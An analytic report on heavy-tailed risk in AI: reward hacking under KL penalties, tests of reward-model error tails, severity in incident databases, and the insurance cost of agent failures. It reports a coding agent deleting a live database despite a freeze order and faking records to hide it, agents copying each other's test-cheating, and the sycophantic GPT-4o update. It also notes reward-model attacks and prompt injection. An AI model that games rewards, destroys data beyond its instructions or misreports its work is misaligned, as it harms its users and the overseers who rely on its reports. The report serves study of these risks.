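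The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. During training, the model learns from answers it produces, and a one-in-a-trillion answer will almost never come up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) gives evidence that the result depends on the training procedure. Two procedures that should have the same optimum reached similar scores, but one produced significantly higher true quality.

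Kwa and colleagues did produce the failure with an artificial error. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, on a score that included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", and adjusted the penalty to target a fixed KL divergence. At first the model wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of the word. Later its answers were mostly "the", and its scores passed a billion.

### When light-tailed errors are safe

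If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, then quality accounts for four-fifths of the variance in scores. Four-fifths of any gain in average score is then a real gain in quality, however strongly training optimizes the score. Kwa and colleagues show more generally that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

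This result is stated slightly too broadly, because it holds only if error tails fall faster than every exponential. If errors are exponential with mean 1 and quality is standard normal, the best model's average score grows without limit as β falls towards 1, but its average quality never rises by more than 1. The KL divergence also grows without limit, unlike in the heavy-tailed case. The paper's parallel theorem, about keeping only answers that score above a threshold, includes the stricter condition.

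Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1. These errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4, and they average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers, so the average quality of the selected answers eventually stops growing as selection gets stricter. The paper gives the limit of that average as 0, but it is 1.

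Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true quality eventually fell with continued optimization in earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both goal and error are light-tailed. The example shows that this can't be true for every kind of dependence and every measure of success.

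True quality could also be heavy-tailed. A commenter on the forum version of the result, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, expected the tails of true quality and the error to be about equally heavy, and argued that almost any outcome would then be possible if the two were not independent. If they are independent and have the same power-law tail, about half of the extreme scores come from answers that really are extremely good, so the failure requires the error to have the heavier tail.

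### What the tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They applied the Hill estimator to the scores. It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law, the result estimates ξ, or 1/α, and should settle at a steady value as k varies. The estimator gives a positive number even for a light tail, so whether the estimate settles matters more than its value. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, which is awkward because reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero.

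On 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with a Hill estimate near 0.20 over part of the range, which would mean an α of about 5. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic source, Starling's scores looked approximately normal and the Hill estimate never settled on a stable value. Zhou objects that the analysis included no generalized Pareto fit and no formal stability check, though a Hill plot does show the estimate at many cut-offs.

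Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the paper also reports a direct search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only 0.019 (the paper prints 0.026). With the same divergence, a model could always give an answer that Starling scores in the top one in 600,000.

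These results suggest but don't establish that errors are light-tailed. The researchers measured scores, not errors, and the Llama texts began with five random tokens instead of real users' prompts. A sample of 16,000 also provides little evidence about one-in-a-billion answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

### Newer reward models

Later work mostly agrees that reward model scores are light-tailed on ordinary answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of scores on model-written answers closely match a truncated normal distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*,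 apply the Hill estimator to each prompt separately and discuss heavy-tailed rewards, but they use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Light tails haven't prevented failures, however. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied a simpler form of optimization, in which a language model writes N answers and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. They used six recent reward models and 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a language model and a mathematics or coding problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

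If both sets of scores are normal, the highest-scoring answer will eventually be a wrong one. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers, or at about seven if the larger standard deviation is 1.5. Here the error depends on whether the answer is right, so the independence assumption fails. Yano and colleagues also show that heavy-tailed scores can be harmless when correct answers have the heavier tail, because selection then keeps improving.

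Reward models can also behave very differently on inputs unlike ordinary answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack on a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. Depending on the version of the attack, 97.6% or 100% of the nonsense responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with this attack under a KL penalty, its scores developed a heavier upper tail, while ratings from a second reward model rose and then fell. The attack passes token codes straight to the reward model, which ordinary training doesn't do, so these results show what optimization can uncover but not how often that happens.

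In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavier-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. As training under the KL penalty continued, the altered scores kept rising while ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The altered scores rank any two answers as the originals do, so a common test of reward models, which only checks whether they prefer the better of two answers, can't detect this problem.

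Ratings held up much better when the penalty was the Rényi divergence, which responds more strongly than KL to large increases in a rare answer's probability. In the worked example, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a penalty of 4.6 nats with the order-2 version, compared with 0.082 with KL. Part of the improvement may simply come from a stronger penalty, since the experiment kept β the same and the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL. The theoretical guarantee also doesn't cover power laws. With a power-law error, the order-2 penalty works only if the error's variance is finite, and at α = 1.5 the order has to be above 3.

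### Rewards from automatic graders

Developers also train models on rewards from automatic graders, such as programs that check a mathematical answer or run tests on code. Like a pass rate, a pass/fail grade has a ceiling and can't be heavy-tailed, and a change with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats can't raise the average grade by more than about 0.2. A strong enough KL penalty therefore limits how much a model can gain from fooling the grader. Under a weak penalty, a model that fools the grader once in a million attempts could learn to do so 99% of the time, which is a KL divergence of about 13.6 nats.

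Other automatic rewards have no such ceiling. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded for profit, which is known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but the agent would have no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the cap. None of these studies measured the tails of errors in such rewards, so the reassuring results for reward models don't apply to them.

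When training relies on a KL penalty, whether optimization fails depends on the shape of the reward model's error tail compared with that of true quality. The average error is a poor predictor. Suppose one reward model has exponential errors with mean 3 and another has power-law errors with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, which also average 3. The second has the smaller median error, 1.6 against 2.1. With a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, training can add at most 1.4 to the average error of the first, but it can add 300 or more to that of the second. A developer who compared the two on a small sample of ordinary answers would probably choose the second.

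## What AI incident databases show about severity

AI incident databases record real events, including fatal crashes and large frauds, whereas scores from judges and classifiers are only proxies for harm. The databases show that AI failures differ enormously in severity, but nobody can estimate a tail exponent for harm from them because of how people collect and rate the entries.

### What counts as one incident

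The public and experts submit reports, mostly from the press, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Editors review them and group those about the same event under one incident number. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an incident is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, so an entry doesn't require proof of harm. In March 2026, the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four each. Atherton (2026) reports on the database's blog that it added 148 incidents between May and July, bringing the incident numbers up to 1618.

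The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a larger and mostly automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then selects and categorizes events that involve AI. The monitor also counts hazards, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In November 2026, the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, nearly 12 times the number in AIID.

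The gap between the OECD monitor and AIID depends on the subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harm to children, took 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor and 47 from AIID.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds ratings to existing AIID entries, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the current number at 1,600. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model first summarizes the reports on an incident and lists the harms. A model then rates each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The scale runs from 1 to 5 for each type of harm. MIT has added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation to the original ten types.

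MIT FutureTech published detailed thresholds for the version of this scale it used in an expert survey. The table shows two of the ten types.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
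| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

Two losses at the same level can differ by a factor of 100, and two death tolls at level 4 by a factor of about 10,000. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the tracker, level 1 also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the number of negligible ratings doesn't show how many small harms occurred.

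### What the ratings show

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed the tracker's data as of June 10, 2026. The data covered 1,498 incidents, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and model-inferred harm of each type. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and ten had a rating of 5.

If the tracker uses the thresholds in the table, the 1,166 incidents cost less than $12 million in total, while the ten together cost at least $1 trillion. A trillion dollars is hard to believe, unless it includes losses like temporary falls in share prices. But losses among recorded incidents would be very uneven even if the model rated all ten one level too high and each cost only $100 million. The ten would still have cost over 80 times as much as the 1,166 put together.

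The study's main results are less informative about severity. A Lorenz curve shows what share of a total belongs to the smallest half of the items, the smallest 90% and so on, and the Gini index summarizes how unequal the shares are. Lorenz zonoids extend the idea to several quantities at once. For each type of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each of the five levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and measured how unevenly they were spread over the levels.

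Environmental harm had the highest index (0.461), followed by damage to infrastructure (0.459) and property (0.450), and malicious content had the lowest (0.359). However, a high index means that most incidents have the same rating, whatever that rating is. If every incident were at one level, the index would be about 0.462. That level would have five times the average count for each of the three ratings, and the other four levels would have none, so the distance between it and each of the others would be 5√3, or about 8.66. The index adds up the distances over all ordered pairs of levels and divides by 2 × 3 × 5², which gives 8 × 8.66/150.

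Environmental harm comes so close to this value because nearly every incident is rated 1. MIT notes that only one incident is rated higher for direct environmental damage. The index would be just as high if every incident were rated an environmental catastrophe.

Giudici and colleagues also calculated a score that rises as ratings move up the scale. For direct harm, this score ranks the ten types in almost exactly the opposite order from the concentration index, with malicious content first and environmental harm last. They caution that a high index doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but suggest that it may help in choosing which harms to examine more closely. The near-reversal is a good reason not to use the index for that purpose.

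### Ratings that miss deaths

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any severe incidents in its study of autonomous vehicles. Of the 75 AIID incidents it examined from 2014 to early 2025, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and three substantial, so 96% were negligible or minor. The three substantial incidents were a navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian.

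Those ratings came from a field for impact on national security. The three do not include the 2016 Tesla crash that killed the driver or the 2018 Uber crash that killed a pedestrian, so both must have been rated minor or negligible. In the table above, a single death is enough for level 3. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using a standard crash-injury scale instead.

They also weighted the levels 1, 3 and 10 to track severity over time. With these weights, the three substantial incidents account for 17% of the total. If each level stood for 100 times the harm of the one below, as the dollar thresholds suggest, the same three would account for 88%. As with the severity scores in *ERRORQUAKE*, the ratings can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

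The ratings are also unreliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was low. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A two-point difference can mean a factor of 10,000 in dollars. Language models may also bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, which would hide extremes.

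Some severity ratings describe harm that never happened. An earlier set of severity labels in the AI Incident Database includes 46 negligible incidents, 19 minor, 12 moderate and six severe, with 16 unclear. Under its definitions, an event that almost killed people can get the same rating as one that did. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) assumes the worst case whenever reports don't establish the outcome. For example, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and the paper assumes that the decision was wrong. Near misses and assumed worst cases are useful for prevention, but they can't be added to actual losses.

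### A power law of press coverage

The clearest power law in incident data is in the number of news reports per incident. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find AI incidents in hundreds of millions of news records and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, 3.5% had more than 20, and the largest had 151. *RiskNet* fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.53 to these counts.

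The paper doesn't specify whether its exponent of 2.53 describes the survival function or the density. A survival function that falls as x^(−α) has a density that falls as x^(−α−1), so the tail exponent α is 2.53 on the first reading, which would mean a finite variance, or 1.53 on the second, which would mean an infinite one. The fitted line appears on a plot of the survival function, which suggests 2.53, but standard fitting methods usually give the density's exponent, which would make α 1.53.

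The published standard deviation, 8.99 reports per incident, helps to decide between α = 1.53 and α = 2.53. If the power law covers all incidents with more than 20 reports and stops at 151, a rough calculation gives a standard deviation of about 9 for the first value and about 7 for the second. The exponent is therefore probably that of the density, which makes α about 1.5.

Even this result depends on the grouping method as well as the news coverage. For each report, the software looked for matches among the 150 most similar reports by text and the 150 most similar by event details. The largest incident has 151 reports, which is suspiciously close to that limit. If α were 1.53 and there were no limit, about 90 incidents should have had more than 151 reports. The result also depends on the rule for merging reports. A looser rule put over 260,000 reports, nearly the whole dataset, into a single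 cluster, while the rule the researchers adopted split 351 known incidents into 476 clusters in a test.

The number of reports about an incident measures press attention rather than severity. The AI Incident Database lists seven reports about a Waymo robotaxi that killed a well-known neighborhood cat in San Francisco, and also seven about 13 Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed freeway construction zones.

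Even if the number of reports tracked harm perfectly, finding the tail exponent of harm would require knowing how fast reports grow with harm, which nobody has measured. If reports grew as the square root of harm, an α of 1.53 for reports would mean an α of 0.77 for harm, and so an infinite mean. If they grew as the square of harm, α for harm would be 3.06, and both the mean and the variance would be finite.

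### How missing minor events distort the tail

Journalists rarely cover minor failures. California offers an unusual chance to see what they miss, because companies testing autonomous vehicles there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with AIID. The reports showed up to 22 collisions a month, while AIID had at most four incidents, and the monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Collisions fell sharply when Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, but AIID showed no matching change.

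Missing events bias the tail exponent if the chance of a report rises with severity, but not if small and large events are equally likely to go missing. Suppose a million AI failures each cost at least $1,000, and losses follow a power law with α = 2, so each tenfold increase in loss cuts the number of events by a factor of 100. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in loss makes a report ten times as likely.

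| Loss | Actual events | Share reported | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 9,900 | 1% | 99 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 99 | 10% | 10 |
| Over $1 million | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The database would have 1,100 events of at least $1,000, 110 of at least $10,000, 11 of at least $100,000 and one of more than $1 million. The number of events now falls by only a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in loss, so an analyst would estimate an α of about 1 and might conclude that the mean is infinite. The actual mean is $2,000, while the average recorded loss would typically be about $6,700. The worst 1% of events would account for about half of recorded losses, compared with only 10% of actual losses.

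In general, if the chance of a report grows as the loss to the power r, the fitted exponent is α − r instead of the true exponent α. The chance can't exceed 100%, so the distortion stops at the loss size where every event is reported. Fitting only losses above that size would give the right exponent, but in this example only one event is that large. Under-reporting can't turn a light tail into a heavy one in the strict sense, although it can make the observed part of the tail look heavier.

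### Incidents of different sizes and kinds

An entry in an incident database can cover one event or thousands. The OECD entry *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026) covers 16 crashes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2024 review of over 750 entries, found that some kinds of incident have no clear boundaries, however carefully editors work.

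In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the entries each describe one person, so almost the whole estimate comes from the other six, which include safety tests and general warnings about chatbots.

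Harm per entry looks extremely heavy-tailed in this example, mainly because editors filed single cases and broad warnings the same way. Splitting a large event into several entries makes the tail look lighter. Editors' choices also affect which events appear together. The 148 incidents that AIID added in mid-2026 include a cluster from Kosovo and a number involving autonomous vehicles, partly because editors worked through older reporting.

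Many harms also have no common unit. On MIT FutureTech's scale, a loss of $500,000 and misinformation affecting thousands of people are both level 2, but Mylius says the levels aren't meant to be equivalent across types of harm. This affects much of the data, since malicious content, civil rights and privacy have the highest severity scores for direct harm in the analysis by Giudici and colleagues. An analyst who wants one distribution of total harm has to decide how to weigh such harms against money or injuries, and that choice can change which incidents count as extreme.

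Incident databases rarely include harms that build up slowly. Li and colleagues point out that AIID treats an incident as a single event, which leaves out gradual damage to the environment or to people's critical thinking. Such harms could total more than all the recorded ones without adding an extreme incident to the databases.

### What would make a tail estimate possible

The financial ratings are good evidence that losses vary by several orders of magnitude, from under $10,000 to at least $100 million, unless the top ratings are wrong by more than one level. Either a lognormal distribution with a finite variance or a power law with an infinite mean could produce that range. The ratings also cover only events that attracted attention, so they don't show what share of all harm the worst events cause.

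A usable estimate of severity would need financial losses or numbers of deaths and injuries, a fixed rule for what counts as one event, and complete reporting of events above a known size. Estimating harm per use would also require a record of total use, such as miles driven or tasks completed, including uses in which nothing went wrong. Even for automated vehicles, the United States has no national requirement to report miles driven, according to the IIHS, a road-safety institute.

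Crash records come closest to meeting these conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) grades each automated-vehicle crash by its most serious injury, from no apparent injury to death, or as "unknown" if the report doesn't say. Researchers can count the crashes at each grade and divide by miles driven where companies publish mileage. The grades don't show how many people died in a fatal crash, so estimating the tail would also require casualty counts.

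New reporting laws will help less than they could. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems but doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only the most serious incidents from a few developers of the most advanced models, and it doesn't require public disclosure either. A complete record of losses above a high threshold would be well suited to estimating the tail if researchers could see it.

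Incident databases would also need a long time to collect enough losses for a precise estimate of the tail. The standard error of an estimated tail exponent α is about α divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. With 100 fully recorded losses and a true α of 1.5, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 1.8. The worst 1% of events would account for 46% of all losses if α were 1.2, but 13% if it were 1.8.

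## What failures of AI agents cost

An AI agent carries out tasks such as editing files, sending messages or moving money with little or no human oversight, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone notices. Nobody has measured how that damage is distributed, and according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents have no record of settled insurance claims yet. The argument for a heavy tail is instead based on how agents' failures turn into losses and on an analogy with cyber incidents, which researchers have studied for longer.

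### Access and irreversible actions

An agent can only do damage through the systems it can access, and companies give agents access to systems of very different value. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that the authority people delegate to an agent affects both how often claims arise and how large they are. The same model might pose a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool and a far greater one inside a payment system. Even if every agent made the same mistake equally often, losses would vary as widely as the value of the systems the agents could access.

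Agents in ordinary use have already deleted important data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on insuring agents, describes a 2025 case at the software company Replit. A coding agent deleted a live database after a user had told it to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In a smaller case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

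In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, says that a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted both the database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full.

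These reports give the damage in files, records and hours, not dollars. The loss depends heavily on whether someone can undo the agent's action. In the PocketOS case, the same mistake would mean a larger loss if Railway could not restore the data. Xu and colleagues score the risk of each action by multiplying its irreversibility by a weighted sum of other factors, such as how much of the system it affects, so an action that only reads data scores zero.

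The largest collection of ordinary agent failures among these sources is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, with 3,607 incidents that users reported online. A language model rated their severity, based partly on how recoverable the harm was. About 41% did no real damage, 38% caused a recoverable loss, 17% caused a loss that was harder to recover from, and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm. If the harmless incidents count as zero and each higher level means three times the harm of the one below, the 3.4% account for a quarter of the total harm. If each level means ten times the harm, they account for 62%. The reports are unverified, and people have more reason to post about a lost database than about a mistake they fixed in a minute.

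### Factors that multiply

The cost of an agent's mistake is often a product of several factors, for example:

cost = value of the data within reach × share damaged × share nobody can restore × total loss per dollar of lost data.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if none of them dominates, so the cost is approximately lognormal.

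If each factor is lognormal, the product is exactly lognormal, no matter how few factors there are. The table assumes that the factors are independent and that each typically varies threefold in either direction (one standard deviation of its logarithm is ln 3, or about 1.1).

| Number of factors | σ of the cost | Mean divided by median | Share of total cost in the worst 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
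| 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 22% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 11 | 45% |
| 6 | 2.7 | 37 | 64% |

None of the four factors in this example is extreme on its own, but together they make the average failure cost 11 times as much as the median one. Positive correlation between the factors makes the tail heavier. For example, an agent with access to the most valuable data may also have access to its backups, as at PocketOS. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, σ rises to 3.5 and the worst 1% of failures account for 87% of the total cost.

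The approximation is less reliable far out in the tail when the factors have upper limits. For example, an agent can't damage more than 100% of the data it can reach. A product of factors with such limits also has a maximum.

Damage that grows until someone notices can follow a power law instead. Suppose an agent corrupts records in a way that doubles the loss every hour, and each hour there is a 50% chance that someone stops it. The chance that the loss doubles at least k times is 0.5^k, while the loss grows as 2^k, so the tail exponent α is 1 and the mean is infinite if nothing limits the growth. If the chance of stopping the agent rises to 75% an hour, α is 2 and the mean is finite. Faster detection can therefore make the tail lighter, whereas preventing some failures only makes them rarer. Faster detection would not have helped PocketOS, where the damage was complete in nine seconds.

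### Failures that many customers share

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one model could therefore cause losses for thousands of businesses at once. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later because many people found the model sycophantic. A flaw in a shared application can also affect many businesses at once. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customers' data.

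Failures may be less correlated than the market shares suggest, because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, many application developers keep a second provider ready, and companies patch flaws quickly. Trout and colleagues say that attacks that could disrupt nearly all agents have so far been demonstrations that caused no major loss.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for what a shared failure does to an insurer. Suppose that in a normal year customers have independent losses averaging I, and that with probability q a common failure raises the average to S. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

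q(1 − q)(S − I)²,

instead of zero. If I is $1,000, S is $50,000 and q is 1%, the expected loss is $1,490 per customer, but the standard deviation never falls below about $4,900. With 10,000 customers, the insurer would expect to pay about $15 million in an average year and $500 million in a year with a common failure. No single customer needs a heavy-tailed loss for this to happen.

Failures can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents built on six frontier models worked on tasks with automated checks that they could pass by cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labeling a cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it.

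The size of such a chain depends on m, the average number of further agents that each cheating agent influences. If m is below 1, a chain involves 1/(1 − m) agents on average. If each cheating agent reached two new neighbors and 44% of them copied it, m would be 0.88 and the average chain would involve about eight agents. With three new neighbors, m would be 1.32 and a chain could spread through the whole network. Near m = 1, chain sizes follow a power law with α = 0.5 until they reach the limits of the network. The experiments measured how cheating spread, not its cost, but they are direct evidence against treating agents' failures as independent.

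### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages the growth of four series: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about misuse and harmful content, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years.

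They still found a fall in 44 of the 45 versions they calculated by leaving out one or two series. The size of the fall is much less certain, ranging from 69% to 89% when a single series is left out. When they compared OpenAI's content moderation with the number of ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025, the ratio fell by only about 12%, perhaps because OpenAI had become better at detecting violations.

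The indices also provide little information about agents, because they mostly reflect consumer chatbots. The incident index mixes actual harm with banned accounts, blocked content and unproven legal claims. There are only three yearly data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. Incident databases inherit biases from the press coverage they rely on. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that the ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed.

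If incidents per use fell by 80% but the average incident became five times as expensive, the cost per use would not change. Trout and colleagues see signs that the largest losses are rising. For 2022, they cite an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honor. For 2025, they cite a lawsuit claiming that false statements by Google's AI search cost the solar company Wolf River Electric tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also expect that some wrongful death suits over chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

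In all these examples, the alleged harm came from what a system told people, not from an agent acting on its own. The larger amounts are claims or predictions, not settled losses. The largest loss tends to rise as incidents become more common, even if severity stays the same. With α = 1.2, the increase in the incident index would roughly triple the largest loss. Tripling is far too little to explain a jump from one passenger's refund to tens of millions of dollars, but the cases are illustrations, not the largest losses from a complete record of each year.

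The report cautiously concludes that losses from agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the largest risks. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the two indices and has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Several co-authors work for insurers or AI developers. These affiliations are a reason to look closely at the choice of examples, although the published limitations show clearly how weak the data are.

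### What cyber losses suggest

Cyber incidents are the closest measured analogue to failures of AI agents, and researchers disagree about how heavy their tail is. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, a 2010 paper by Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, found that the number of personal identities lost per incident followed a power law with α of about 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. *Hype and Heavy Tails*, by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, found that data breach sizes followed a lognormal distribution, which implies a finite mean. A later study by Dacorogna and colleagues also found that expected cyber losses were finite, according to *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (Chong, Linders and colleagues, 2023).

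These results are closer than they look. The tail of a lognormal with σ = 3 steepens slowly. Its local exponent, the α of a power law with the same slope at a given point, is about 0.65 at the top 7% of events and 1.1 at the top 0.1%. A modest sample from that range could easily resemble a power law with an infinite mean, even though the true mean is finite, at 90 times the median.

The first two studies also counted records, not money lost. As with the press reports in the previous section, the exponent for losses depends on how fast cost grows with the count. If the cost of a breach grew as the square root of the number of records, an α of 0.7 for records would imply an α of 1.4 for dollars, so the mean loss would be finite.

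As with the systems in these studies, agents reach valuable data through networks, many companies depend on the same suppliers, and victims have reasons to keep losses quiet. But criminals choose valuable targets, whereas an agent with similar access is as likely to delete a database by accident at a small company as at a large one, which might make accidental losses less extreme. This difference disappears when an attacker takes control of an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads.

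Zhu points out that agents can also cause large losses without any security breach, through bad decisions or unauthorized actions. Cyber data may not cover such losses at all. Past losses may also be a poor guide because agents are changing quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, whereas Chong and colleagues had 103,061 cyber incidents recorded between 1987 and 2018. The analogy with cyber losses makes it plausible that agent losses span several orders of magnitude, but it doesn't justify using a particular cyber exponent for agents.

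### When pooling stops helping

Insurance works best when many customers face similar, independent risks, the insurer can calculate the chance of loss, and customers can afford the premium. Failures shared across customers make the risks less independent. Heavy tails can make the chance of loss hard to calculate and the premium unaffordable, even when every loss is independent.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers whose AI agents together cause an average of 100 losses a year, and losses follow a power law with α = 1.2 and a minimum of $10,000. The average loss is $60,000, so the insurer expects to pay $6 million a year. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a one-in-200-year loss. Here, the largest single loss at that level is about $38 million, more than six years' expected claims. If losses had the same average but followed an exponential distribution, the largest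 single loss at that level would be about $0.6 million.

Signing up more customers helps an insurer only if expected claims, and therefore premiums, grow faster than the largest losses. The next table shows how the one-in-200-year largest loss changes when the number of customers, and with it premium income, grows tenfold.

| Distribution of losses | Growth in the largest loss |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 times |
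| Power law, α = 1.5 | 4.6 times |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 6.8 times |
| Power law, α = 1 | 10 times |
| Power law, α = 0.7 | 27 times |

At α = 1.2, a larger pool still reduces the risk per customer, but slowly. At α = 1, the largest loss grows in proportion to the number of customers, and below 1 it grows faster than that. The mean loss is also infinite in both cases, so no premium would be high enough to cover unlimited losses.

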